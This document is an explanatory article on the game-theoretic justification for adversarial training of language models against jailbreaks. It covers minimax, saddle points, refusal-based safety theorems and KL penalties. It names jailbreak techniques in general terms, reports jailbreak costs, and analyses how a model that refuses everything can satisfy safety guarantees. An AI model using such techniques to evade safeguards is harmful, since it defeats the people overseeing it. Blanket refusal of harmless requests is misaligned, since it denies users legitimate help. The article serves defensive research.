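# Saddle-point and minimax justifications for adversarial training of language models

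## Adversarial training as a game, and what a saddle point is

Adversarial training aims to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. An attacker searches for inputs on which the model fails, the developers train the model on those inputs, and the attacker then searches for failures in the updated model. Much of the theory comes from work on image classifiers. With large language models, the inputs are prompts and the failure is usually a harmful response. The model being trained is the defender. The attacker can be a person, a search algorithm or another language model.

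A common justification for adversarial training comes from game theory. The defender wants to minimize a loss and the attacker wants to maximize it, so the two play a zero-sum game, in which one player gains exactly what the other loses. According to this argument, if training brings the game to an equilibrium, the resulting defender is safe against every attack. The argument draws on John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. The theorem holds only under certain conditions, but some of what people want from it doesn't require the theorem.

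### Jailbreaks, policies and judges

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained it to withhold. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, describes an adversarial user who designs prompts to elicit objectionable content. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists techniques such as role-play, coded language, odd spellings, translation, and conversations that open with harmless questions and gradually move towards the forbidden one.

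Such prompts are much easier to find for some models than for others. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested, although finding them took more expert time than before for some models. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models. It counted an attack as universal when it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same method found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, so finding one that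 way would cost more than $14,200. Even when a search finds nothing, some other prompt might have worked, and the formula below covers all permitted prompts, found or not.

Mathematically, we can represent the model as a policy $\pi$ that gives each prompt $x$ a probability distribution $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ over responses $y$. We use a distribution because language models usually sample their responses, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful response the next. The policy also includes any filter that blocks some prompts before they reach the model, since the filter changes which responses a prompt can get.

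The game then needs a way to score the responses. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, a training method in which a single language model plays both attacker and defender. In the underlying theory, a reward model rates each prompt and response between −1 and 1. The defender maximizes this rating and the attacker minimizes it; negating the rating gives a loss. In the actual training, the attacker also wins when the defender refuses a harmless request. Without such a rule, a defender could do perfectly by refusing everything.

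Developers call the scoring model a judge, and judges make mistakes. They are usually checked against human labels, as when Robey compared six judges with the majority vote of three expert annotators on 100 prompts and responses. The results of such a check may not hold under new conditions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges against human labels while varying the attacks, victim models and categories of harm. The judges separated harmful from harmless responses poorly across different attacks, and how much worse they did depended on the pairing of attack and victim. A theorem about the game therefore applies to the judge's scores, and an attacker who maximises the judged loss will exploit the judge's errors as well as the victim's real failures.

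In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) question whether the game should be zero-sum. They point out that if the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, the attacker can win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They instead give the two players objectives that are not exact opposites. The minimax justification requires a zero-sum game, so the rest of this section assumes one.

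### The min-max formula

The formula that later work cites comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They studied image classifiers, where an attacker changes each pixel slightly and the network mistakes one object for another. Their training objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

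Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for an image drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ for its correct label. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ from a permitted set $\mathcal{S}$, for example all changes that move no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation that gives a given network the highest loss on a given image. The expectation averages that loss over images, and training is the outer problem of finding the weights that minimize the average.

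Mądry and colleagues trace such formulas back to the statistician Abraham Wald, and cite two papers from 2015 that had already considered versions for adversarial training. Their contribution was largely experimental. They found that the method worked rather well with a strong enough attack in the inner step and a large enough network. Their network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attack they tried, and their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, kept about 46%.

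For a language model the ingredients need replacing one by one. Both Liu and colleagues and Paulus and colleagues start from a seed request $s$, which the attacker rewrites into a prompt $x$ meant to deceive the defender. With $S(s)$ for the set of permitted rewrites and $\ell$ for the judged loss, the counterpart of the formula is

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\max_{x\in S(s)}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,\ell(s,x,y)\Big].$$

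$S(s)$ is hard to define because, unlike a limit on pixel changes, "the same request in other words" can't be reduced to a number. Paulus and colleagues use a judge to decide whether a rewrite is faithful to its seed, and an unfaithful rewrite never wins. They also penalise the attacker for straying far from a reference language model, which keeps the prompts readable. Changing the judge or the penalty would change the game, so a guarantee for the original game may not hold for the new one.

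Since the attacker may choose a rewrite separately for each seed, we can treat an attack $a$ as a rule that assigns a rewrite to every seed. If $L(d,a)$ is the expected loss of defender $d$ against that rule, the formula simplifies to $\min_d\max_a L(d,a)$. The worst-case loss of a fixed defender $d$ is $\max_a L(d,a)$, and a robust optimum is a defender with the lowest worst-case loss in its class.

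Mądry and colleagues' guarantee is that if the worst-case loss is small, the loss is small for every permitted attack, because no permitted attack can cause a larger loss than the worst one. This argument doesn't involve a saddle point, although they call their objective a saddle point problem.

### Who commits first

The order of min and max determines who moves first. In $\min_d\max_a L(d,a)$, the defender chooses a policy, and the attacker sees it and responds with whatever does the most harm. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) uses adversarial training as its first example of such a sequential game. This order also fits deployment, where a company releases a model and people then spend months probing it. In $\max_a\min_d L(d,a)$, the attacker commits first and the defender tailors a policy to the known attack.

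The defender commits to a rule for answering prompts, which it can do long before any prompt arrives. The order in which the players commit is therefore separate from the order of the conversation, where the attacker's prompt always comes before the defender's response.

Going second can never hurt, and the proof takes two lines. Pick any defender $d'$ and any attack $a'$. Then

$$\min_d L(d,a')\ \le\ L(d',a')\ \le\ \max_a L(d',a).$$

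The first inequality holds because $d'$ is one of the defenders over which the minimum ranges, and the second because $a'$ is one of the attacks over which the maximum ranges. Now the left end depends only on $a'$ and the right end only on $d'$, and the inequality between them holds for every pair. So choose the $a'$ that makes the left end as large as possible and the $d'$ that makes the right end as small as possible:

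$$\max_a\min_d L(d,a)\ \le\ \min_d\max_a L(d,a).$$

This inequality is called weak duality, and it holds for any loss for which the maxima and minima exist. The difference between its two sides is the duality gap, which measures how much worse the defender does when it must reveal its choice before the attacker moves.

A small invented example has a large gap. A company can run either filter A or filter B in front of its model, and an attacker gets one attempt, using either of two attacks. The loss is the chance that the attempt succeeds.

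| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Worst case for the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Filter B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Success against the better filter | 0.2 | 0.1 | |

If the company commits first, the attacker responds to filter A with attack 1, which succeeds with probability 0.9, and to filter B with attack 2, which succeeds with probability 0.6. The company therefore picks filter B, and the defender-first value is 0.6. If the attacker commits first, the company responds to attack 1 with filter B, which reduces the attack's chance of success to 0.2, and to attack 2 with filter A, which reduces it to 0.1. The attacker therefore picks attack 1, and the attacker-first value is 0.2. The duality gap is the difference between these values, 0.4.

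Papers on language models differ in which player moves first. Liu and colleagues write their objective as a minimum over attackers of the maximum over defenders of the defender's reward. In terms of losses, this is $\max_a\min_d$, where the attacker commits first, which favors the defender. *MAGIC* (2026), a later method of attacker-defender training, presents the same objective as a game with simultaneous moves. In *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025), the defender moves first and the attacker plays its best response, meaning the strategy that does best against a fixed strategy of the other player. If the gap is zero, these papers differ only in presentation, but in the filter example, using the wrong order would understate the attacker's chance of success by a factor of three.

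### Robust optima without saddle points

A saddle point is a pair $(d^*,a^*)$ from which neither player gains by deviating alone:

$$L(d^*,a)\ \le\ L(d^*,a^*)\ \le\ L(d,a^*)\qquad\text{for all } d \text{ and } a.$$

The left half means that no other attack does more damage to $d^*$, and the right half means that no other defender does better against $a^*$. In a zero-sum game, a saddle point is the same as a Nash equilibrium. The filter example has no saddle point as it stands. If the company starts with filter A and the attacker with attack 1, the company would switch to filter B. The attacker would then switch to attack 2, the company back to filter A, and the attacker back to attack 1.

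Saddle points and the duality gap are two views of one fact. Suppose $(d^*,a^*)$ is a saddle point. Then

$$\min_d\max_a L(d,a)\ \le\ \max_a L(d^*,a)\ =\ L(d^*,a^*)\ =\ \min_d L(d,a^*)\ \le\ \max_a\min_d L(d,a).$$

Weak duality gives the opposite inequality, so all these quantities are equal and the gap is zero. Conversely, if the two values are equal, a robust optimum and the best attack for an attacker who commits first together form a saddle point. *Minimax theorems*, a set of University of Michigan lecture notes, has proofs of both directions.

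It follows that the defender's half of a saddle point is always a robust optimum, but a robust optimum need not be half of any saddle point. For example, filter B is the best single filter the company can commit to, even though the game has no equilibrium in single filters.

Jin and colleagues distinguish whether a best worst-case defender exists from whether it matters who commits first, two questions that discussions of adversarial training often conflate. A best worst-case defender exists if the loss is continuous and both players choose from closed and bounded sets in finite dimensions. The worst-case loss is then a continuous function of the defender, so it reaches its minimum on the defender's set. This holds however many local minima and maxima the loss has.

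The order of play can change the loss, as an example from Jin and colleagues shows. Let the defender choose an angle $x$ and the attacker an angle $y$, both between 0 and $2\pi$, and let the loss be $\sin(x+y)$. If the defender announces $x$ first, the attacker can pick a $y$ that brings the loss to 1, whereas the defender can bring it to −1 if the attacker goes first. The gap between these values is 2, the entire range of the function, so there is no saddle point. Every $x$ is still a robust optimum, because every $x$ has the same worst-case loss.

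They are also all useless, because 1 is the highest loss the game allows. Mądry and colleagues saw something similar in practice when they trained small networks against a strong attack and the networks ended up giving every image the same label. Safety requires the minimum worst-case loss to be low, and proving that the minimum exists or that the order of play is irrelevant does not show that it is low.

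Liu and colleagues want a saddle point because their safety guarantee assumes one. They prove that if the two policies reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to any prompt scores at least zero, the score they assume for a bare refusal. *MAGIC* objects that this bounds only the average over sampled responses, so a bad response can be offset by several good ones. Liu and colleagues add that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. A saddle point also certifies that further training within the same class of defenders cannot reduce the worst-case loss. If some attack $a^*$ causes a loss of at least $v$ against every defender in the class, none of them can have a worst-case loss below $v$. At a saddle point such an attack exists, with $v$ equal to the current defender's worst-case loss.

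### Mixed strategies and von Neumann's theorem

So far each player has picked one option and stuck to it, which is a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. For example, the company could pick a filter at random for each attempt, using filter A with probability $p$ and filter B otherwise. The loss is then the attacker's expected chance of success. In the defender-first order, the attacker learns $p$ but cannot see which filter was drawn. The attacker doesn't need to randomise in reply. Roth (2017) notes in *Zero Sum Games and the MinMax Theorem* that whoever moves second always has a pure strategy among the best responses, because the average over several options cannot exceed the best of them.

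Von Neumann's theorem covers every zero-sum game in which both players have finitely many pure strategies. It guarantees a single number $v$, the value of the game, together with a mix for each player. The defender's mix keeps the expected loss at or below $v$ whatever the attacker does, and the attacker's mix keeps it at or above $v$ whatever the defender does. Hence

$$\min_{p}\max_{q} L(p,q)\ =\ v\ =\ \max_{q}\min_{p} L(p,q),$$

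where $p$ and $q$ range over mixed strategies and $L(p,q)$ is the expected loss. Etessami (2026), in *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem*, adds that the pairs of mixes with this property are exactly the Nash equilibria. Randomising closes the gap completely: a player can publish its probabilities in advance and lose nothing by it.

If the company draws filter A with probability $p$ and filter B otherwise, attack 1 succeeds with chance $0.9p+0.2(1-p)=0.2+0.7p$, and attack 2 with chance $0.1p+0.6(1-p)=0.6-0.5p$. The first rises with $p$ and the second falls, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. This gives $1.2p=0.4$, or $p=1/3$, and both attacks then succeed with chance $13/30$, about 0.433. Similarly, if the attacker uses attack 1 with probability $q$ and attack 2 otherwise, the chance of success is $0.1+0.8q$ against filter A and $0.6-0.4q$ against filter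 B. The smaller of these is largest where they are equal, at $q=5/12$, and the chance of success is again $13/30$.

The company has cut its worst-case loss from 0.6 to 0.433 by putting a third of its weight on filter A, even though A alone is worse than B. A helps because it is strong where B is weak. Any $p$ between 0 and $4/7$ improves on B alone, but above $4/7$ attack 1 succeeds more than 60% of the time. If the attacker could tell which filter was running before choosing an attack, the loss would be $\tfrac13\cdot 0.9+\tfrac23\cdot 0.6=0.7$, worse than the 0.6 from always using B. These figures assume a single attempt, and the odds change if the attacker can try again.

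Against the attacker's equilibrium mix of $5/12$ and $7/12$, filter A, filter B and every mixture of the two have the same loss, $13/30$, so all of them are best responses. A company that trained only against this attack distribution could therefore finish with filter A, see a loss of 0.433 in its tests, and still be open to an attack that works 90% of the time. To be robust, the defender has to play its own half of the saddle point, not just any best response to the equilibrium attacker.

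The theorem surprised people at the time. According to Roth, Émile Borel had proved a special case for small matrices and believed the general statement was false. Roth's proof has the two players play the game repeatedly, which makes it unusually relevant to training. Suppose the defender-first value $v_1$ exceeded the attacker-first value $v_2$ by some $\varepsilon>0$. The defender chooses among $n$ pure strategies using a learning rule that keeps a weight on each, lowers the weights of those that have done badly, and picks each strategy with probability proportional to its weight. Over $T$ rounds, this rule's average loss exceeds that of the best single strategy in hindsight by at most $2\sqrt{\ln n/T}$. In every round, the attacker plays a best response to the defender's current mix of strategies.

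The average loss is at least $v_1$, because the defender in effect commits first in each round. The best single strategy in hindsight faces the average of all the attacks played. The attacker could have committed to that mix in advance, so the strategy's average loss is at most $v_2$. Together these give $v_1\le v_2+2\sqrt{\ln n/T}$. With $T=16\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, the last term is $\varepsilon/2$, which contradicts the assumption that $v_1-v_2=\varepsilon$.

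Roth's proof closely resembles adversarial training, with a defender that keeps learning and an attacker that keeps finding the worst case. But in the proof, learning means shifting probability among a finite list of complete defenders, and the expected loss is linear in those probabilities. Ordinary training instead adjusts the weights of one network.

Sion's *On General Minimax Theorems* (1958) extended the equality from finite lists of choices to continuous ranges, and to losses that are not linear in the choice. Roughly, the theorem requires that any blend of two permitted choices also be permitted, and that the loss have a suitable shape in each player's choice. Whether a language model meets these conditions depends on whether the defender is taken to choose its response probabilities or its weights.

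## Why an optimum exists when the defender may use any policy

Suppose first that the defender can set its response probabilities freely and separately for every prompt. We can call such a policy tabular, because it could be written as a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each response. Real language models aren't tabular, because changing the weights to fix the response to one prompt also shifts the responses to many others. Researchers who prove equilibrium guarantees for attacker-defender training nevertheless assume tabular policies, mostly to show that an equilibrium exists. Under that assumption, a robust optimum exists and is easy to describe.

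### A vast but finite game

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and the system accepts prompts of at most $n$ tokens, there are $1+V+V^2+\dots+V^n$ possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a limit of 1,000 tokens, for example, that is slightly more than $10^{5000}$. Responses also have a maximum length, so the set $X$ of prompts and the set $Y$ of responses are both finite. A deterministic defender always gives the same response to the same prompt, so there are $|Y|^{|X|}$ possible deterministic defenders. That is too many to list, but von Neumann's theorem only requires the number to be finite.

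Tabular policies are the mixed strategies of this game. A tabular defender normally samples a response from the matching row after receiving a prompt. Sampling one response from every row in advance would amount to choosing a deterministic defender at random, and each prompt would get each response with the same probability as before. So von Neumann's theorem applies, and the game has a saddle point.

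*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to multi-turn mosaic attacks, in which the attacker splits a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. With a fixed number of turns, the attacker has finitely many complete plans, each of which fixes a harmful objective and a next prompt for every possible history. The defender also has finitely many plans, so the game has a value, which is a probability of harm when expressed as a loss. In the proof, the players randomise over complete plans rather than separately at each turn. The two methods are equivalent for a player who remembers everything, but a defender that sees only part of the conversation may be unable to coordinate its random choices from one turn to the next.

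### One prompt at a time

Von Neumann's theorem leaves open whether the players have to randomise. Here they don't, provided that the defender sees the prompt and the loss $\ell(x,y)$ depends only on the prompt $x$ and the response $y$. The expected loss of a policy $\pi$ on a prompt is an average over responses, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term:

$$L(\pi,x)\ =\ \sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\ell(x,y)\ \ge\ \min_{y}\ell(x,y)\ =:\ m(x).$$

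The defender reaches $m(x)$ by always giving a response with the lowest loss for that prompt. Because a tabular defender fills in each row of the table independently, its choice for one prompt never gets in the way of its choice for another. A single deterministic defender $d^*$ therefore reaches $m(x)$ on every prompt at once. Now let $x^*$ be a prompt on which $m$ is largest. For every prompt $x$ and every policy $\pi$,

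$$L(d^*,x)\ =\ m(x)\ \le\ m(x^*)\ =\ L(d^*,x^*)\ \le\ L(\pi,x^*).$$

These are the two halves of the saddle-point condition, so $(d^*,x^*)$ is a saddle point in pure strategies. The duality gap is zero, and the value of the game is

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{x}L(\pi,x)\ =\ \max_{x}\min_{y}\ell(x,y).$$

Game theorists call this method backward induction. We first find the last mover's best reply in every situation that player could face, and then find the earlier mover's best choice given those replies.

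The filter example had a gap, and randomising helped, because the company had to pick one filter for all prompts. If it could identify the attack from the prompt alone, it could send attack 1 through filter B and attack 2 through filter A, and the attacks would succeed with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. The worst case would then be 0.2, compared with 0.6 for the best single filter and 0.433 for the best random mix. This is also the value when the attacker commits first, so the gap would disappear.

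Adding seed requests changes the argument little. For each seed $s$, the attacker picks the permitted rewrite with the largest $m(x)$, and $d^*$ is still the best reply to all these rewrites. In a conversation, $x$ must represent everything the two sides have written so far, and the induction runs from the last turn back to the first. The argument fails if a harmless and a harmful user could send the same prompt but should get different responses, because a row of the table then has no entry that is best for both.

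The value is the loss on the worst prompt, under the best response to that prompt. The robust optimum is therefore harmless everywhere exactly when every prompt has some response that the judge scores as harmless. The obvious candidate is a refusal. If the judge scores every response to some strange string of symbols as harmful, even a refusal, that one prompt pushes the value to its maximum however well the defender handles everything else.

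### Two guarantees that rest on refusal

Liu and colleagues base their safety theorem on the defender's option to refuse every prompt. In terms of losses, they assume that an unsafe response has a loss of 1, a safe one has a loss of 0 or less, and a bare refusal has a loss of 0. Helpful safe answers can have losses down to −1. For contradiction, suppose that at a Nash equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt $x_0$. An attacker who always sent $x_0$ would cause a loss of 1. The equilibrium attack must do at least as well, so it also causes a loss of 1. But the defender could then reduce its loss to 0 by refusing every prompt, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

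The proof covers every prompt, including those the equilibrium attacker never sends, since the attacker could switch to any of them. The policy need not be tabular, as long as the defender has the option of refusing every prompt, which is plausible for any chat model. The proof does assume that an equilibrium exists. We know that one exists for tabular policies, but it may not for a restricted class of defenders, in which case the theorem wouldn't apply.

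Liu and colleagues use an objective in which the attacker commits first, which is weaker than the equilibrium their theorem assumes. The value of this objective equals the defender-first value only if the duality gap is zero. The gap is zero for tabular policies, but even then a defender can solve the attacker-first problem without being safe. Suppose the best committed attack is to send one particular prompt every time. A defender that refuses that prompt and answers all others harmfully is a best response to this attack, so the pair solves the attacker-first problem. The pair is not an equilibrium, because the attacker would gain by switching to another prompt.

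*MAGIC* uses a stricter kind of equilibrium, called subgame-perfect. The defender must give a best response to every prompt, whether or not the attacker would send it, and the attacker must do as well as possible given those responses. The paper's theorem states that if every prompt has a refusal or other fallback whose loss is at most 0, then at such an equilibrium every response the defender gives with positive probability also has a loss of at most 0.

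The proof repeats the prompt-by-prompt argument. For a given prompt, the lowest expected loss of any policy is the lowest loss of any single response, $m(x)$. A policy that gives a worse response with positive probability has an expected loss above $m(x)$, so it isn't a best response. Hence the defender gives only responses with loss $m(x)$, which is at most the loss of the fallback. The proof doesn't use the attacker's half of the definition or the assumption that one player's gain is the other's loss, so the result would hold even if the attacker chose prompts at random.

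The theorem therefore establishes only that a defender which responds as well as possible to every prompt will respond safely whenever it can. The difficulty is obtaining such a defender, and *MAGIC* acknowledges that computing an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models. Its training alternates between the players, holding one fixed while the other improves, so it corrects the defender only on the prompts that the current attacker writes.

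### Is safety on average enough?

*MAGIC* objects that Liu and colleagues guarantee safety only on average, which could mean an average over prompts or over the responses a model samples for a prompt. Their theorem covers each prompt separately, so it averages only over responses. Their proof writes $\pi_D(y_A)$ as though the defender had a single response to each prompt, and for such a deterministic defender the conclusion holds exactly as stated. For a defender that samples, the same argument shows only that the expected loss on every prompt is at most 0.

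A small invented game with two prompts shows the difference. On prompt 1, the best response is a refusal, which has a loss of 0. On prompt 2, a careful helpful answer has a loss of −1 and a harmful answer has a loss of 1. The attacker always sends prompt 1. The defender refuses prompt 1 and, on prompt 2, gives the careful answer or the harmful one with equal probability. The expected loss is 0 on both prompts, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to prompt 2. The defender can't do better on prompt 1, and its policy on prompt 2 has no effect while the attacker never sends that prompt. These strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender would answer prompt 2 harmfully half the time.

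Subgame perfection rules this out, because a coin toss isn't a best response to prompt 2. So the objection is correct for the theorem as Liu and colleagues set it up. How much it matters depends on how far below 0 the loss of a good answer can go. If the best response to a prompt has loss $-b$, an equilibrium of this kind can include harmful responses to that prompt with probability up to $b/(1+b)$. This bound is one half for $b=1$, about 9% for $b=0.1$, and zero for a prompt on which a refusal is the best response.

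The objection doesn't hold under the reward that Liu and colleagues use in training. The defender receives a fixed reward for a harmless response and another for correctly deciding whether to refuse. Every prompt has some response that earns both, which is a refusal if the prompt is harmful and a harmless answer if it isn't. The value of the game is therefore the lowest loss that the scoring allows. At an equilibrium, the defender's expected loss on each prompt can't exceed that value, so every sampled response must have the lowest loss. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is enough to guarantee this if the policy is tabular and the judge's verdict depends only on the prompt and the response.

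### The model that always refuses

A model that refuses everything satisfies the safety conclusions of both theorems. In the theoretical game of Liu and colleagues, its loss is 0 on every prompt. Refusing everything can even be the defender's strategy in an equilibrium. If no response to some prompt beats a refusal, and the attacker always sends that prompt, neither player gains by switching strategies, even though the model also refuses every harmless question.

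La Malfa and colleagues prove this for mosaic attacks, in a game that scores only harm. They assume that a conversation in which the defender refuses at every turn is never harmful. Refusing everything then gives a loss of 0, the lowest possible, against every attacker, so it is a robust optimum and forms a Nash equilibrium with any attacker's best response. They present the result as extending to conversations a weakness found in self-play, where copies of one model take both roles. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) identified that weakness in *The Attacker in the Mirror*.

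*MAGIC* does better because it uses a stricter equilibrium, subgame perfection, which requires the defender to give a best response to every prompt. The defender earns 1 point for a harmless response, plus half a point if it was right to answer or refuse, or minus half a point if it was wrong. Refusing a harmless request therefore earns 0.5, while a helpful answer earns 1.5. The refusal still counts as safe under the theorem's definition, but it isn't a best response, so a subgame-perfect defender would answer. Its usefulness comes from the scoring and the best-response requirement, not from the safety theorem.

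Usefulness can also be built into the game. La Malfa and colleagues propose considering only defenders that never produce a harmful conversation and choosing the one with the highest worst-case helpfulness. Liu and colleagues suggest restricting both players: the defender must not refuse harmless requests, and the attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts. Contrary to their claim, their theorem does not quite apply word for word to this restricted game. Its proof compares the equilibrium defender with one that refuses everything, and the new restriction excludes that defender.

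One can repair the proof by comparing with a defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones safely. The repaired theorem assumes that every prompt has a permitted response that is safe. This assumption can fail when a prompt is harmless from one user and dangerous from another, because forbidding refusal may leave no safe response to it. In practice, Liu and colleagues replace the restrictions with finite penalties, which approximate the restricted game more closely as they grow.

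### What a KL penalty does to the optimum

Most training methods add a further term to the objective, a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The reference is usually the model as it was before this round of training, and the penalty keeps the text fluent. Its size is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\ =\ \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

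which is zero when the two policies agree on the prompt and grows as the new policy favours responses that are unlikely under the reference. Paulus and colleagues penalise both players in this way, with a weight $\beta$, and use the penalty to argue that their game has exactly one equilibrium.

For the defender, the penalised problem again splits by prompt. On each one, the defender minimises $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\ell(x,y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Paulus and colleagues point out that this problem is strongly concave when written with rewards, which in terms of losses makes it strongly convex: the objective curves upward everywhere, like a bowl, and has a single lowest point. They also give that point explicitly:

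$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ =\ \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{-\ell(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\ell(x,y)/\beta}.$$

To check this, substitute the formula for $\pi^*$ into $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ and rearrange. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\ell(x,y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\ =\ -\beta\log Z(x)\ +\ \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

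The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero for $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive for every other policy. Once the defender's responses are fixed, the attacker's problem has the same form. Its solution multiplies the reference probability of each rewrite by the exponential of the rewrite's expected score divided by $\beta$.

This is backward induction with a penalty added. Like *MAGIC*'s theorem, it doesn't require a zero-sum game, so it suits Paulus and colleagues, whose players' objectives aren't exact opposites. The attacker's penalty makes it send every permitted rewrite that the reference attacker could have produced, if only with a tiny probability, so the defender has to respond well to all of them. Without the penalty, an equilibrium attacker may never send certain prompts, and the defender can then misbehave on them without lowering its payoff, as it does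 on prompt 2 in the coin-toss example.

The argument for a unique equilibrium assumes that the defender knows more than it does. The score depends on the attacker's original request and on whether that request was harmful, so the optimal response does too. The trained defender, however, sees only the rewritten prompt. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the defender has to infer the rest from the prompt. But if two requests can lead to the same prompt, the best response depends on how often the attacker uses the prompt for each. The defender's problem is then no longer independent of the attacker's, so the argument fails as written.

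Even where the argument works, the penalised optimum isn't fully safe. The exponential in the formula for $\pi^*$ is never zero, so the defender keeps giving every response that the reference model could give. Suppose that on some prompt the reference model gives either a harmful response or a refusal, and that the harmful one costs 1 more. At the optimum, the odds of the harmful response are the reference odds multiplied by $e^{-1/\beta}$. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta=0.1$, the harmful response keeps a probability of

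$$\frac{e^{-10}}{1+e^{-10}}\ \approx\ 0.000045,$$

or about 1 in 22,000. Reference models are often much worse than even on a good jailbreak, so the table also gives the result for a prompt on which the reference model responds harmfully 99% of the time.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Harmful probability at the optimum, reference 50% | Harmful probability at the optimum, reference 99% |
|---|---|---|
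| 1 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.0045 |
| 0.05 | $2\times10^{-9}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ |
| 0.01 | $4\times10^{-44}$ | $4\times10^{-42}$ |

A weight of 0.1 is realistic. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which also trains an attacker and a defender together, uses 0.1 for the attacker and 0.05 for the defender. Liu and colleagues use 0.01, and *MAGIC* sets the weight to 0. These weights aren't directly comparable, because the penalty's effect depends on the gap in loss divided by the weight, and the methods scale their rewards differently. Still, the table suggests that a small penalty weight reduces safety very little, provided that training gets near the optimum and the judge rates the harmful response a full 1 worse than the refusal. If the judge mistakenly rates it only 0.1 worse, then with $\beta=0.1$ the probability of the harmful response at the optimum is 0.27 when the reference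 model's is 0.5.

*MAGIC*'s guarantee that no sampled response is ever unsafe fails if the penalty has any positive weight, unless the reference model was already incapable of unsafe responses. With a penalty, one can promise at most that unsafe responses are rare.

A less obvious drawback of the attacker's penalty is that the equilibrium attacker is no longer the worst-case attacker, because the penalty favours prompts that the reference attacker would plausibly write. Suppose the reference attacker would produce a jailbreak made of odd symbols with probability $10^{-30}$, and the jailbreak scores 1 higher than any other prompt. With $\beta=0.1$, its probability rises by a factor of at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which leaves it near $10^{-26}$. A tabular defender would still have the right response in that prompt's row of the table, but a trained network would never encounter the prompt,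 so a low loss at equilibrium would be no evidence of how the network responds to it. Paulus and colleagues accept this limit deliberately. They target attacks in natural language and suggest leaving the others to filters that detect improbable text.

### A convergence proof and its conditions

None of the guarantees so far shows that training would reach the equilibrium. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers such a proof for a somewhat different game. The defender is a guardrail classifier, a small model that labels text as safe or unsafe, rather than a model that writes responses. The attacker is a text generator that takes a labelled example and rewrites it, often in another language, so that the label stays correct but the classifier gets it wrong. The classifier's loss is $-\log p(y\mid\tilde x)$, where $\tilde x$ is the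 rewritten text, $y$ is its true label, and $p(y\mid\tilde x)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to that label. The generator maximises this loss minus a KL penalty on its rewriting.

The prompt-by-prompt argument doesn't work here because the classifier isn't given a text's label. Its best response is to assign each label its probability given the text. If three quarters of the occurrences of some text come from unsafe examples, the best classifier assigns the unsafe label probability 0.75, and this probability depends on the generator's policy. Deng and colleagues therefore need a minimax theorem, and they use the version for continuous choices, which requires the objective to be convex for the player who minimises and concave for the one who maximises. The loss $-\log p$ is convex in the classifier's probabilities. The generator's expected gain is linear in its own probabilities,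 and subtracting the KL penalty leaves an objective that is concave in them. An equilibrium therefore exists when the sets of texts are finite and the classifier must give each label a probability of at least some $\gamma>0$.

The existence of an equilibrium implies nothing about how good the classifier is. If the generator rewrote safe and unsafe examples into the same texts with the same probabilities, the equilibrium classifier would assign every text the same probability of being unsafe, equal to the overall share of unsafe examples.

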